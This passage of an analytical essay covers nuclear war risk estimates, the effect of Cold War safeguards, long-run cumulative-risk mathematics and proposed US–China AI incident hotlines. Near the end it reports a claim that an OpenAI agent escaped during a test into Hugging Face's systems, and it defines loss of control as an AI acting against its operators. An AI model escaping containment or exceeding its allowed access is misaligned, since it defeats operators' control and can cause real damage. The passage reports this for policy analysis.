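| Secure crisis network linking all nuclear-armed states | 25% | 15% |
| Reviews by each state of how its weapons might be used by mistake | 20% | 10% |
| All nuclear-armed states ratify the ban on nuclear tests | 10% | 5% |
| US president can no longer order nuclear use alone | 10% | 3% |

The medians for a package of six policies, including these four, were 50% and 42%. A smaller group of 25 specialists gave a median estimate of 20% for the reduction from a new treaty like New START. These figures are judgements, not measurements, and the specialists with the most experience tended to expect smaller reductions. The medians imply that no single measure would remove most of the risk, although about a quarter of the specialists thought the crisis network alone would cut it by more than half.

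Newer work gives no reason to expect more precise figures. Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) describes three workshops at which 36 experts and forecasters estimated how hypothetical crises with North Korea, Russia and China might escalate. Their answers varied so much that the organisers called the uncertainty "extraordinary". The report also describes how, in March 2022, eight forecasters with excellent records estimated the chance of dying from a Russian nuclear weapon over London in the following month. The highest estimate was about four million times the lowest. Nuclear forecasters have almost no events to learn from, unlike weather forecasters, who can correct their methods using thousands of days of weather.

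Two older estimates help show the range. In 2005, the median estimate among 79 security experts was a 20% chance of a nuclear attack somewhere in the world within ten years. No attack came, which is easily consistent with a 20% forecast. Baum reports that Carl Lundgren put the chance of nuclear war during the Cold War at 61%. For the Cuban crisis, Lundgren used 21.3%, the average of Bundy's estimate and the midpoint of Kennedy's range. *Time to Nuclear Armageddon* (Graves, 2019) converts Lundgren's result to about 1.4% a year.

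| Estimate | What it counts | Yearly risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hellman, 2008 | Nuclear use after a crisis over Cuba | 0.2–1% |
| Hellman, 2020 | Full-scale nuclear war | 0.3–3% |
| Barrett and colleagues, 2013 | Inadvertent US–Russian war | 0.02–7%, median 0.9% |
| Lundgren, 2013 | Nuclear war during the Cold War | About 1.4% |
| Security experts, 2005 | Any nuclear attack, including terrorism | About 2.2% |
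| Williams and colleagues' specialists, 2024 | More than 10 million deaths | About 0.25% |
| Williams and colleagues' superforecasters, 2024 | More than 10 million deaths | About 0.05% |

The published estimates can't show a trend, because no group of experts seems to have answered the same question regularly from the 1960s to the present. For example, the difference between Lundgren's 1.4% and the specialists' 0.25% doesn't show that the risk has fallen by more than 80%, because Lundgren was estimating the risk of any nuclear war and used a different method.

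### Dividing the credit

The choice of starting year affects how much the measures seem to have achieved. Most of them came after 1962, probably the most dangerous year on record. The next few years would almost certainly have been safer even if governments had done nothing, because extreme years are usually followed by more ordinary ones. A comparison with the late 1950s would be fairer, but there is no good estimate of the risk in those years either.

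A measure also can't remove more risk than comes from the pathway it addresses. The numbers below are invented to illustrate this, with the total risk before any measures set at 100.

| Pathway | Risk before | Share the measures remove | Risk after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deliberate attack | 10 | 20% | 8 |
| Escalation from a crisis or war | 45 | 20% | 36 |
| False alarm | 30 | 50% | 15 |
| Unauthorised use | 10 | 90% | 1 |
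| Accident | 5 | 80% | 1 |
| Total | 100 | 39% | 61 |

In this example, locks that remove 90% of the risk of unauthorised use reduce the total risk by 9 points. A hotline and naval rules that remove only 20% of the risk of escalation also reduce the total by 9 points. If unauthorised use had started at 40 points and escalation at 15, the locks would have removed 36 points and the hotline and naval rules only 3. So to work out how much a lock reduced the risk of war, we need to know how large the risk of unauthorised use was originally, even if we know exactly how well the lock worked.

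Better relations also make it harder to say how much the measures achieved, because they make every pathway less dangerous. Suppose they halve all the risks in the table. Together with the measures, they cut the total from 100 to 30.5. The measures account for 39 points of that fall if they are counted first, but only 19.5 if better relations are counted first. There is no single true share to give the measures, because either cause alone would have removed the 19.5 points that separate the two figures.

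### Other reasons the risk may have fallen

The effect of the measures is hard to separate from that of détente because governments signed most agreements when relations were already improving. The hotline followed the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, the naval agreement came at a friendly summit, and the launch agreement of 1988 came as the rivalry was fading. The agreements probably improved relations too, since a successful small agreement made the next one easier. But if governments adopt a measure only when relations are good, it will look more effective than it is.

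Weapons that could survive a first strike may have lowered the risk more than any agreement did. During the 1960s and early 1970s, both superpowers put many of their missiles in submarines and hardened silos. This made a deliberate attack close to suicidal and gave leaders less reason to fire on an unconfirmed warning. These forces came out of the arms race, and the governments would probably have built them without any interest in each other's safety. Both governments could still launch quickly, so some of the danger from false alarms remained.

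Another reason is the nuclear taboo, the widespread belief that using nuclear weapons is unthinkable. In Korea, Vietnam and Afghanistan, nuclear powers accepted stalemate or defeat against opponents who had no nuclear weapons. Fear of the opponents' powerful backers explains part of this restraint, but probably not all of it. In Baum and colleagues' model, a government launches a nuclear attack when its inclination to use the weapons rises above its threshold for doing so. In those terms, détente lowered the inclination and the taboo raised the threshold. But the taboo may be weakest when it is most needed, after a nuclear weapon has been used. Participants in the Carnegie workshops generally thought that concern for the taboo would hardly affect an American president's response to an enemy's nuclear attack.

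The end of the Cold War should have lowered the risk from escalation more than other risks, because it removed most of the disputes that could have started a crisis. It did less to reduce the risk from false alarms in calm periods, which account for about half the average risk in the main version of Barrett and colleagues' model. Dangerous encounters also continued. In 1999 a British general in Kosovo refused an American order that he feared could lead to fighting with Russian troops, telling his superior that he would not start World War III.

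The number of nuclear-armed countries also grew, from five in 1970 to nine by 2006. Participants in the study by Williams and colleagues divided their estimate of the risk fairly evenly among five rivalries, including India and Pakistan, the Korean peninsula, and China and the United States. If they are right, even a large fall in the risk between Washington and Moscow would have lowered the world's total risk by a much smaller proportion. Most of the Cold War measures don't apply to the other rivalries.

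Robert McNamara, who was defence secretary in 1962, thought the world had been lucky. Luck can explain why there was no war, but unlike the other explanations, it can't lower the risk of one. The amount of luck needed depends on the size of the risk. At 1% a year, the chance of getting through 77 years without a nuclear war was nearly even, and at 3% it was one in ten. A single incident could have carried a much higher risk. Hellman thinks 25% is not an unreasonable estimate of the chance that the Soviet submarine would fire its torpedo, since by some accounts one of the two officers involved wanted to. That estimate is very rough, but if it is anywhere near right, the outcome depended a lot on who happened to be on board.

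### Do near misses show that safeguards fail or that they work?

The political scientist Scott Sagan argued that nuclear accidents are hard to prevent because of how large organisations work. Their systems are so complicated and closely connected that a small fault can spread in ways nobody foresaw, and each added safeguard is another part that can fail. Officers who report mistakes may damage their careers or their service, so the organisation learns less than it should. In Sagan's view, good people and good intentions don't fully solve these problems.

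Kenneth Waltz, Scott Sagan's opponent in a well-known debate, thought that the prospect of retaliation made leaders so careful that the chance of nuclear war was close to zero. Others defend the organisations that handle nuclear weapons. They point out that airlines and aircraft carriers do dangerous work for years with few disasters by using backups, training constantly and studying mistakes carefully. On this view, a false alarm that officers catch is evidence that the safeguards work.

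The American alarms of 1979 and 1980 offer some support to both sides. The June 1980 alarm supports Sagan, because NORAD's own test messages had created a new way to fail. But officers dismissed the alarm within minutes, and NORAD then changed the messages, so the organisation learned from its mistake.

How close an incident came to disaster depends on how many safeguards were left when it ended. Suppose there are four independent safeguards and each fails one time in ten. If the first stops an alarm, three remain, and the chance that all three would have failed is one in 1,000. If the first three fail and only the last stops it, the chance of disaster was one in ten. The American alarms look more like the first case, while some events of October 1962 look more like the second. In Alaska, for instance, fighters took off with nuclear-armed missiles to escort a lost American spy plane home,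 and according to Sagan, only each pilot's discipline controlled whether he used them.

The optimists' argument is weakest in assuming that safeguards fail independently, because a crisis can weaken several at once. Leaders expect an attack, officers are tired, forces are on higher alert, and NORAD may need less evidence to report an attack with high confidence. A good record in calm years is therefore weaker evidence about a crisis than it seems, and Sagan has the better case on this point. The optimists are more convincing about ordinary peacetime errors, because none of the hundreds that occurred is known to have brought a president close to launching.

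It is less clear whether organisations learn enough from near misses. Ward Wilson complained in Arms Control Wonk (2013) that investigators study every air crash closely while scholars of nuclear weapons ignore apparent failures of deterrence. Williams and colleagues' survey shows that people are unsure what lessons governments would draw. If a nuclear weapon went off by accident before 2030, about half of the specialists would raise their forecast of catastrophe, but roughly 15% of participants would lower it because they think the shock could push governments to take more care.

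### Did safety encourage bolder conduct?

People sometimes respond to safety equipment by taking more risks. If naval rules halve the danger of each encounter but captains then have twice as many encounters, the total risk stays the same. Chinese officials worry that a reliable hotline with Washington could encourage this kind of risk-taking.

The clearest Cold War example of a safety measure encouraging risk-taking is the coded lock, because the promise of locks helped the Kennedy administration justify sending more warheads to Europe. The hotline may also have made it easier for the Soviet premier to send his threat of June 1967. These cases show that risk-taking can offset some of a measure's benefit, but neither shows that a measure made things worse overall. Naval incidents, by contrast, seem to have fallen after 1972, although they should have risen if captains had become bolder.

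Secure missile forces are probably the more serious case. A government that feels safe from a nuclear first strike may be readier to threaten or fight a conventional war because it believes its opponent won't dare to escalate. But measures that slow a launch or give advance notice of missile tests provide very little protection, so they seem unlikely to encourage a government to start a crisis.

### Which reductions are well supported

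The best-supported claims are about measures that physically removed a danger. Crashes like those at Palomares and Thule could no longer happen in the same way once bombers stopped routinely flying with nuclear weapons aboard. Local commanders couldn't fire short-range weapons in a panic after those weapons had left the front line. Locks left far fewer people able to use a weapon without permission, at least where crews didn't already have the codes. These claims don't depend on how often nuclear war has occurred, but nobody knows how much each measure lowered the total risk.

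There is reasonable evidence, but not proof, that advance notices made missile tests less alarming, that naval rules reduced careless encounters, and that the treaty banning intermediate-range missiles gave Soviet leaders more time to judge a warning. The evidence that the hotline prevented a war is much weaker. The hotline probably made a dangerous exchange somewhat safer for a few hours in 1967.

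The yearly risk of nuclear war between Washington and Moscow was very likely lower in the 1990s than in the early 1960s. By then both sides had forces that could survive an attack, the main disputes had ended, and no later crisis had been as dangerous as the one over Cuba. The risk may have fallen tenfold, or by much less. The measures probably deserve a modest share of the credit for reducing the risk of deliberate war and escalation, and a larger share for reducing the risk of unauthorised use and accidents.

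It is much less certain that the risk is still that low. In 2024 the specialists' median estimate was a 5% chance that fighting between Russia and the United States would kill more than 500 people in a single year before 2030. They thought such fighting would roughly triple the risk of a nuclear catastrophe.

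## How low must a yearly risk be to be managed indefinitely?

If the risk of nuclear war stays the same every year, war must eventually come, and how long that takes depends on the size of the risk. In 1960 the British novelist C. P. Snow, who had trained as a scientist, made a stronger claim. He called nuclear war within ten years "a mathematical certainty", as Joseph Nye recalls in The Strategist's *Is nuclear war inevitable?* (2022), but the decade passed without one.

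| Constant yearly risk | Cumulative risk over 100 years | Cumulative risk over 1,000 years | Years until catastrophe is more likely than not |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 63% | 99.996% | 69 |
| 0.1% | 10% | 63% | 693 |
| 0.01% | 1% | 10% | About 6,900 |

The acceptable yearly risk depends on how long the danger lasts and how much total risk people will accept. When the accepted total is small, the yearly limit is roughly that total divided by the number of years. Accepting a 1% chance of catastrophe in a century, for example, means keeping the yearly risk to about 0.01%. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (2026), a paper on space settlements, uses the same target as a design example. The central estimates for nuclear war, from about 0.05% to more than 1% a year, are five to more than a hundred times that target. Even a yearly risk of 0.2% adds up to about 15% over an 80-year life, which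 Hellman's *Rethinking National Security* compares to a round of Russian roulette.

A yearly risk of 0.01% is too low to confirm by waiting. After n years without a catastrophe, we can be 95% confident only that the yearly risk is below about 3/n. The 77 years since 1949 therefore give a ceiling of about 4%, and a ceiling of 0.01% would take about 30,000 years without a catastrophe. Any claim that a risk is that low has to be based on knowledge of how the failures could happen.

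Uncertainty about the yearly risk also changes the long-run odds. If 1% and 0.01% seem equally plausible, the chance of 1,000 years without a catastrophe is about 45%, nearly all of it from the possibility that the true risk is 0.01%. A constant risk equal to the average of the two, about 0.5%, would leave less than a 1% chance.

### Why the risk has to keep falling

If the yearly risk of catastrophe stays at p, the chance of having avoided one is multiplied by 1 − p each year. Because 1 − p is less than 1, this chance eventually falls below any given level, so the chance of never having a catastrophe is zero. At a yearly risk of 0.01%, the chance of having avoided one falls below one in a million after about 138,000 years. Hellman, in *Nuclear War*, compares this to Russian roulette. Someone who plays every day with a 600-chamber revolver instead of a six-chamber one will last a hundred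 times as long on average, but will still die.

Nye objects that coin tosses and revolvers are misleading because human affairs are not independent trials. The year 1963 was safer precisely because 1962 had been so frightening. He is right about the history, but the proof doesn't need independence, since each yearly risk is already the risk given that the previous years were safe. What his objection does supply is a reason to think the risk can fall. (He also gives the other side a figure that is too high. A 1% risk every 40 years adds up to 87% after 8,000 years, not 99%.)

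Now let the risk differ from year to year and call it p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on. Lasting survival is possible only if these numbers have a finite sum. The proof has two halves:

- **If the sum is infinite, catastrophe is certain.** For any p, 1 − p is no greater than e^(−p). The chance of n safe years is therefore at most e^(−(p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ)), which shrinks to zero as the sum grows without limit.
- **If the sum is finite, survival is possible.** The chance of at least one catastrophe is never more than the sum of the yearly risks. With a finite sum, there must be some year after which all the remaining risks add up to less than a half. Anyone who gets that far has a better than even chance of never having a catastrophe, and the chance of getting that far is above zero as long as no single year's risk is 100%.

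If a yearly risk falls towards zero too slowly, catastrophe is still certain eventually. For example, yearly risks of 1%, 1/2%, 1/3%, 1/4% and so on have an infinite sum. But catastrophe would in that case take around 10^30 years to become more likely than not, so this is not a practical concern. *What is existential security* points out that a constant risk of one in 100 trillion a year would add up to only about 1% over a trillion years. For any future of limited length, a constant yearly risk is acceptable if it is small enough.

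If the yearly risk falls by the same proportion every year, the sum of all future yearly risks is finite. *The Probability of Nuclear War* (Avenhaus, Fichtner and colleagues, 1989) showed that such cuts keep the eventual probability of war below 100%, whatever the starting risk. It also showed that the eventual probability is 100% if the proportion cut each year itself shrinks at a constant rate.

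Take a risk that starts at 1% a year and halves every decade. The first ten years contribute 10 percentage points, the next ten 5, then 2.5, and the whole infinite series adds up to 20. Multiplying out the exact yearly chances gives about an 82% chance of never failing. Eubanks (2008), in *Survival Strategies*, expresses such totals as "years at risk", the number of years at the starting level that would be as dangerous as the entire future. In this case the answer is 20 years. Two other paths come from the physicist Richard Garwin, who designed the first hydrogen bomb, and the philosopher Toby Ord:

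| Path | As dangerous as | Chance of ever failing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% a year, halving every decade | 20 years at the starting risk | 18% |
| 1% a year, falling by a fifth every year (Garwin) | 5 years at the starting risk | 5% |
| 1% a century, falling by a tenth every century (Ord) | 10 centuries at the starting risk | 10% |

Nye quotes Garwin's 5% and says that people can live moral lives with it. Perhaps they can, but the required decline is extremely steep. The yearly risk would have to fall about ninefold every decade, reaching one in seven million after half a century. Even halving the risk every decade would have meant a 64-fold fall between 1962 and 2022. The risk of war between Washington and Moscow may have fallen tenfold by the 1990s, but it is doubtful that it has stayed that low.

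### Ten bad years in a century

In practice, risk falls unevenly. If a century has 90 calm years with a 0.1% risk of catastrophe each and ten bad years with a 5% risk each, the chance of getting through the calm years is 0.999^90, or 91%, and the chance of getting through the bad ones is 0.95^10, or 60%. The chance of getting through the whole century is therefore about 55%.

Most of the risk comes from the ten bad years. Removing all the risk from the 90 calm years would raise the chance of survival only from 55% to 60%. Halving the risk in each bad year would raise it to 71%, and having five bad years instead of ten would raise it almost as much. This is why it is especially important whether nuclear forces stay on lower alert during a crisis.

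In *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Hellman (2022) judged that the world had been playing nuclear Russian roulette once every fifteen years before Russia invaded Ukraine, and was now playing once a year while the war lasted. With a six-chambered revolver, these rough judgements imply that the yearly risk rose from about 1.2% to 17%.

Slow-moving measures of danger miss such episodes. Scouras (2019), in *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk*, gives the example of the Doomsday Clock, which the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists has used since 1947 to signal how close it thinks the world is to nuclear war. The Cuban missile crisis occurred during a period when the clock indicated declining risk, and the failed coup against Mikhail Gorbachev came in 1991, the year the clock reached its safest setting.

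### The risk of staying and the risk of moving

All these calculations assume that risk builds up with time, but some risks are taken only once. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* traces the distinction between state risks and step risks to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A state risk comes from being in a certain situation and grows with the time spent there. A step risk, also called a transition risk, comes from moving into a new situation and generally doesn't grow if the move takes longer.

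Armed missiles on alert are a state risk, because every year they stay on alert adds some risk. The first atomic test, in July 1945, carried a step risk. Three years earlier, physicists at a seminar in Berkeley had considered whether an atomic explosion could start a fusion reaction in the nitrogen of the air and burn up the atmosphere. Scouras writes that their calculations led them to conclude this was virtually impossible. Another year of checking would not have made the explosion itself any more dangerous.

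So there is a general reason to leave a dangerous state quickly but none to hurry a dangerous step. The two can also be traded against each other. Suppose a disarmament plan carried a one-off 5% risk of war while governments put it into effect, and then ended a yearly risk of 0.1% for good. That 5% equals the risk of about 51 more years under the old arrangement. Over the next 30 years the plan would make war more likely, and over the next 200 much less likely. If ten years of preparation could lower the one-off risk to 3%, the delay would be worthwhile, since ten more years at 0.1% add only about 1%. (*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) and *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) divide the risk from AI in the same way.)

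Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024) that if dangerous levels of technology lead to safe ones, developing technology faster lowers total state risk, because society spends less time in danger. A society that stops developing technology keeps its current yearly risk, so it is certain to fail eventually. Going back to the technology of 1924 might make the world safer at first, but it would then have to live through the nuclear standoffs again.

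The argument depends on every relevant technology speeding up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which protective measures improve at a fixed pace while risky technology accelerates, and total risk goes from finite to infinite. For step risks, they find that faster progress could raise or lower total risk. The 2025 version of their paper concludes that the rate of progress with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and may easily be high. This is a good reason not to stop progress forever, but it gives much weaker support for hurrying in any particular decade.

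### Will the dangerous period end?

If a constant risk can't be carried forever, people must hope that the present danger is temporary. Carl Sagan imagined that many civilisations gain the power to destroy themselves before they are wise enough to handle it. Some "place limits on what may and what must not be done" and survive what he called "the time of perils", while others perish. The philosopher Derek Parfit thought that humanity was living at the "hinge of history" and had to get through its most dangerous few centuries. Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), calls the present situation "unsustainable". In an interview with Andy Fitch, he compared it to walking along a narrow ledge that people have to cross because they can't step back.

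Ord is concerned with existential catastrophes, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. Scouras argues that nuclear war could kill billions but that there is no credible way for it to kill everyone. If he is right, survivors of a nuclear war could rebuild and face the same yearly risk again. The mathematics is the same for either kind of catastrophe, but a society that can recover may reasonably accept a higher yearly risk than one that can't.

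Ord thinks humanity has a "risk budget" for its entire future, and that each generation should use as little of it as possible. He doesn't think this requires ever greater effort, because a lasting institution or a better understanding of the dangers lowers the risk for many centuries, and there may be a limited number of dangerous technologies left to invent.

In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad replies that the hope works only if the dangerous period is short and the risk afterwards is very low. At a risk of 20% a century, the chance of surviving two centuries is 64%, but the chance of surviving twenty is about 1%. He also doubts the three main reasons for expecting the danger to end.

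The first reason is growing wisdom, which Thorstad thinks lacks detail. If wisdom means unity, governments would act for all of humanity and not just their own citizens. India and China each have more than 15% of the world's people, so unity would multiply the number of people their governments care about by less than seven. The United States has about 4%, so its number would multiply by about 25. Thorstad thinks the risk has to fall much further than increases of that size could explain. Greater patience is no easier to rely on, because voters may reject a government much more patient than they are.

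Growing wealth could also bring the risk down. As people get richer, additional consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they should spend more on safety. Risk would then rise at first and later fall, as some economists think pollution does. Thorstad objected that an early version of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model treated consumption as the source of danger, when the real source is technology, and that each country would rather let others pay for safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner have since built a model in which technology raises the risk, and they believe it withstands his criticism. It does answer his point about technology, but it still assumes that a single planner makes the choices, when in practice rival governments make them.

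The last reason is space settlement, which would give humanity backup copies. Eubanks illustrates how much copies can help with a hard drive that has a 50% chance of failing each year. If the owner adds one independent copy every year and replaces any that fail, the data have a 29% chance of lasting forever. But any constant chance of losing all the copies at once makes eventual loss certain again. Thorstad notes that settlements on Mars would survive an asteroid striking Earth, but a deliberately made disease could travel between planets. Natural disasters are also a small part of the problem. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that such disasters have a less than one in 870,000 chance of causing human extinction each year.

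Thorstad has shown that nobody has yet given a strong reason to count on the danger ending, though he hasn't shown that it will last. The nuclear record supports his caution. The end of the Cold War removed most of the superpowers' disputes, but thirty years later specialists were again estimating the risk of a war between Russia and the United States.

### What keeps a low risk low

The tables above assume that someone keeps the safeguards working. The effect of this upkeep is clearest when two devices back each other up. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* considers two independent units that each break down about once in ten years. If people take a week to notice and fix each fault, both units will be out of action at the same time about once in 2,600 years. If people take a day, this will happen about once in 18,000 years.

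Political safeguards also break down. Suppose a set of agreements lowers a yearly risk from 1% to 0.1%, but each year there is a 2% chance that governments let them lapse:

| What happens to the agreements | Cumulative risk over 100 years |
| --- | --- |
| They never lapse | 10% |
| They can lapse, and governments restore them after five years on average | 16% |
| They can lapse, and governments never restore them | 43% |

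The yearly chance of losing the agreements looks small, but it more than quadruples the risk of catastrophe over a century if nobody can restore them. Most of that extra risk disappears if governments restore them within a few years. Officials who know how to rebuild an agreement can therefore matter as much as the clause meant to make it permanent. When New START lapsed in February 2026, neither the United States nor Russia had a replacement ready.

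Safeguards also need later generations to care about them, which is harder when the safeguards have worked. People usually learn safety from accidents, but Ord points out that nobody can learn from a catastrophe that leaves no second chance. He says governments will have to find the will to act without vivid examples from the previous generation. Anyone who was an adult during the Cuban missile crisis is now over 80. Ord suggests official representatives for future generations, perhaps with seats in a legislature. These might help, but Thorstad reasonably asks whether institutions founded now would still exist, or have successors, in the very distant future. Even the Washington–Moscow hotline, one of the oldest Cold War measures, has lasted only 63 years.

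### When a limited period is enough

A high yearly risk can be tolerable if it ends soon. In 1991 and 1992, trains carried short-range nuclear weapons to Russia from the other Soviet republics. The withdrawal took about eight months, and guards had to keep the weapons safe only until the trains left. Even if the risk of a disastrous theft had been as high as 5% a year, the total risk over those months would have been about 3%.

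Nuclear weapons as a whole have no such end date. Hellman, writing when the world had about 50,000 of them, said that destroying half or even all of them would not remove the danger, because people would still know how to build more. He wanted governments to give up threatening and fighting wars altogether. Nye agrees that the knowledge will last, but he thinks people today owe future generations roughly equal chances of survival, not a complete absence of risk. A constant low risk could meet that standard, since each generation that is born would face the same odds as the last. It would not meet Ord's standard, because the cumulative risk would still climb towards 100%.

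When nobody knows how long a danger will last, its yearly risk has to be low compared with the yearly chance of ending it. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year of a political settlement that removes the danger for good. The chance that catastrophe comes before the settlement is about 5% if the yearly risk is 0.1%, and about a third if it is 1%. If a settlement is impossible, catastrophe is eventually certain at any constant yearly risk above zero.

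Halving the yearly risk therefore helps about as much as doubling the yearly chance of a settlement. But if a safer rivalry makes governments half as likely to settle it, the safeguards prolong the rivalry without reducing the overall chance that it ends in catastrophe.

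## Can hotlines, notices and rules of conduct work for AI?

On 25 September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. Companies in both countries build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Criminals or terrorists could misuse such models, for example to attack computer networks. The models can also malfunction. The worst malfunction would be a loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions in a way they cannot stop or reverse.

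A hotline between governments can help keep one country from mistaking another's AI accident for an attack, though it does little to prevent misuse or malfunction. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) warns that a government may have too little time and information to tell a technical failure from a hostile act, and may retaliate. Xiao, who is deputy director of a security institute at Tsinghua University in Beijing, mentions an OpenAI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own. During a test, it reportedly escaped into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If the agent had entered a Chinese electricity grid instead, officials in Beijing would have had to work out whether Washington had sent it. Unlike a Cold War false alarm, in which there was no attack, such an incident would do real damage, and the mistake would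 be about who intended it.

### What the two governments agreed

President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping decided in May to start official talks on AI. Negotiators held the first of these in September during a round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). At their summit in Washington later that month, the two leaders made the talks a standing dialogue and added the channel.

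ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes each government's three-sentence description of the agreement. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents", while the Chinese government wrote "AI" in both places. Trump dislikes the term AI and uses "super intelligence" for the same technology. But researchers usually reserve the term for AI far more capable than people, so an official could read "SI incident" as excluding a failure in an ordinary model. The White House also said the next exchange would take place "by November", while the Chinese government said "in November".

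Neither version defines an incident, names the offices that will run the channel or sets a time limit for a warning. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that nobody knew what would trigger a message. The 1963 hotline memorandum, by contrast, specified the cable route and the number of teleprinters. The Chinese list of results, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), includes a separate promise by the two militaries to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible".

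### Shenzhen, November 2026

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had worked on the channel before the summit, said in a speech on 10 November that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release. Trump had sounded less keen in September, when he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

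On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced AI chips. Xiao had advised both governments to avoid new technology restrictions just before a dialogue. The two presidents still met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports. In the same interview he also gave a narrower version, that no major military operation should start without human involvement. Only the first version would cover a patrol drone choosing its own course.

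According to Xinhua's report of the meeting, Xi said that the two countries should guard against AI risks and keep AI under human control at all times. The report does not mention military decisions, the dialogue or the channel. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, adds that neither government has explained how the military pledge will work. Like the 1994 promise to stop aiming missiles at each other, the pledge would be hard to check, because outsiders can't see whether an officer or a program approved an order. An officer who has five seconds to accept a computer's recommendation also counts as "involved" in the decision.

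The pledge would still go further than the one Xi and President Joe Biden made in 2024, when they affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written before the autumn summits, called the 2024 pledge the only concrete understanding on AI that the two countries had reached.

It is not clear whether the November session of the dialogue took place. On 8 October a reporter asked China's foreign ministry when it would meet and whether senior officials would attend. The spokeswoman, Mao Ning, referred the question to the responsible Chinese department, according to the financial news site 华尔街见闻.

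Negotiators ran short of time in September, so they left most of the practical work for that session. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary by 玉渊谭天, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, lists what they still had to settle: which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what should happen if one side fails to report. The published accounts of the Shenzhen meeting don't answer any of these questions.

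### Who should call whom, and about what?

Proposals for an AI hotline are older than the agreement. *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl, 2024) proposes one for military and civilian AI, based on the hotline of 1963 and on the 1971 agreement that required each superpower to report an unexplained nuclear incident at once. In one of its scenarios, an American drone loses contact with its swarm in the South China Sea, and the US military tells Chinese forces that the drone's actions are unintended. In another, China learns that an AI system from a third country is gathering money on the stock markets and trying to get into critical infrastructure, and calls Washington so that the two governments can stop it together.

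Ruhl also suggested that governments announce major training runs, in which a company builds a new model, much as they announce missile launches. The practice transfers badly to training runs because a test missile can look like an attack, whereas a training run looks like a busy data centre. Announcing a run would show a rival how fast the work was going without preventing any particular misreading. Notices make more sense for activities the other side will see and could misjudge, such as a large exercise with autonomous ships.

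Karson and Koh, of the American AI policy institute IAPS, offer a more detailed design in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, published after the May summit. They define an incident as a single event in which an AI system malfunctions, behaves unexpectedly, or is misused or tampered with, and so endangers life or property badly enough to need an urgent large-scale response. The definition excludes slow problems, such as a model that gradually gets worse at its job, and attacks that one government clearly blames on the other, which they leave to other channels.

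Karson and Koh would put civilian agencies in charge, because political quarrels usually disrupt military contacts first. Calls on the defence ministries' telephone link also require 48 hours' notice. The US State Department, which already runs the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, would lead for the American government, with technical help from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government office that tests new models by agreement with the main companies. The Chinese foreign ministry would work with the Cyberspace Administration, which oversees security checks on models before release. Officials would exchange technical facts and send routine messages between emergencies to keep the line working.

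The choice of officials matters because it was one reason the previous talks failed. When the two governments met in Geneva in May 2024, the Americans sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks. The Chinese sent foreign-policy officials who wanted the United States to lift its export controls, according to Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* also describes China as treating the talks partly as a way to steady the whole relationship. The Geneva channel lapsed when the American administration changed. The new dialogue began inside the trade talks, which gives both sides a reason to keep it going but could also expose it to the next tariff dispute.

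Chinese writers disagree about how much to ask for at the start. Xiao would begin with just named emergency contacts in the relevant agencies. 玉渊谭天 wants firm deadlines and some way of dealing with a side that doesn't report, because without reports there is no record of cases to show how the risk is changing. That is a good argument for reporting but a weaker one for penalties, since a government that expects punishment for reporting late has a reason to decide that nothing reportable happened. The 1988 launch agreement has lasted mainly because neither side gains by hiding a missile test.

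China also wants more countries involved. Its foreign ministry said in September that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). A month later, Foreign Minister Wang Yi called for "globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). Karson and Koh prefer to start with two parties, because a small group is easier to coordinate, and let others join later. The 1972 naval agreement spread in a similar way, when American allies made their own versions with Moscow.

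### Rules for ships and aircraft without crews

A commission that advised the US Congress on AI and national security suggested a successor to the 1972 agreement, called the International Autonomous Incidents Agreement. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, later developed the idea. Ruhl adds that Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the Chinese army, has pointed to the 1972 rules as a model for managing the rivalry.

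Some of those rules would be easy to apply to uncrewed ships. Engineers can program a ship to keep clear of other vessels and not to simulate attacks. Signals are harder, because a captain has to know whether an approaching uncrewed boat can recognize a warning and whether anyone is watching through its cameras. An agreement could require uncrewed vessels to broadcast that they have no crew and to answer a few standard signals.

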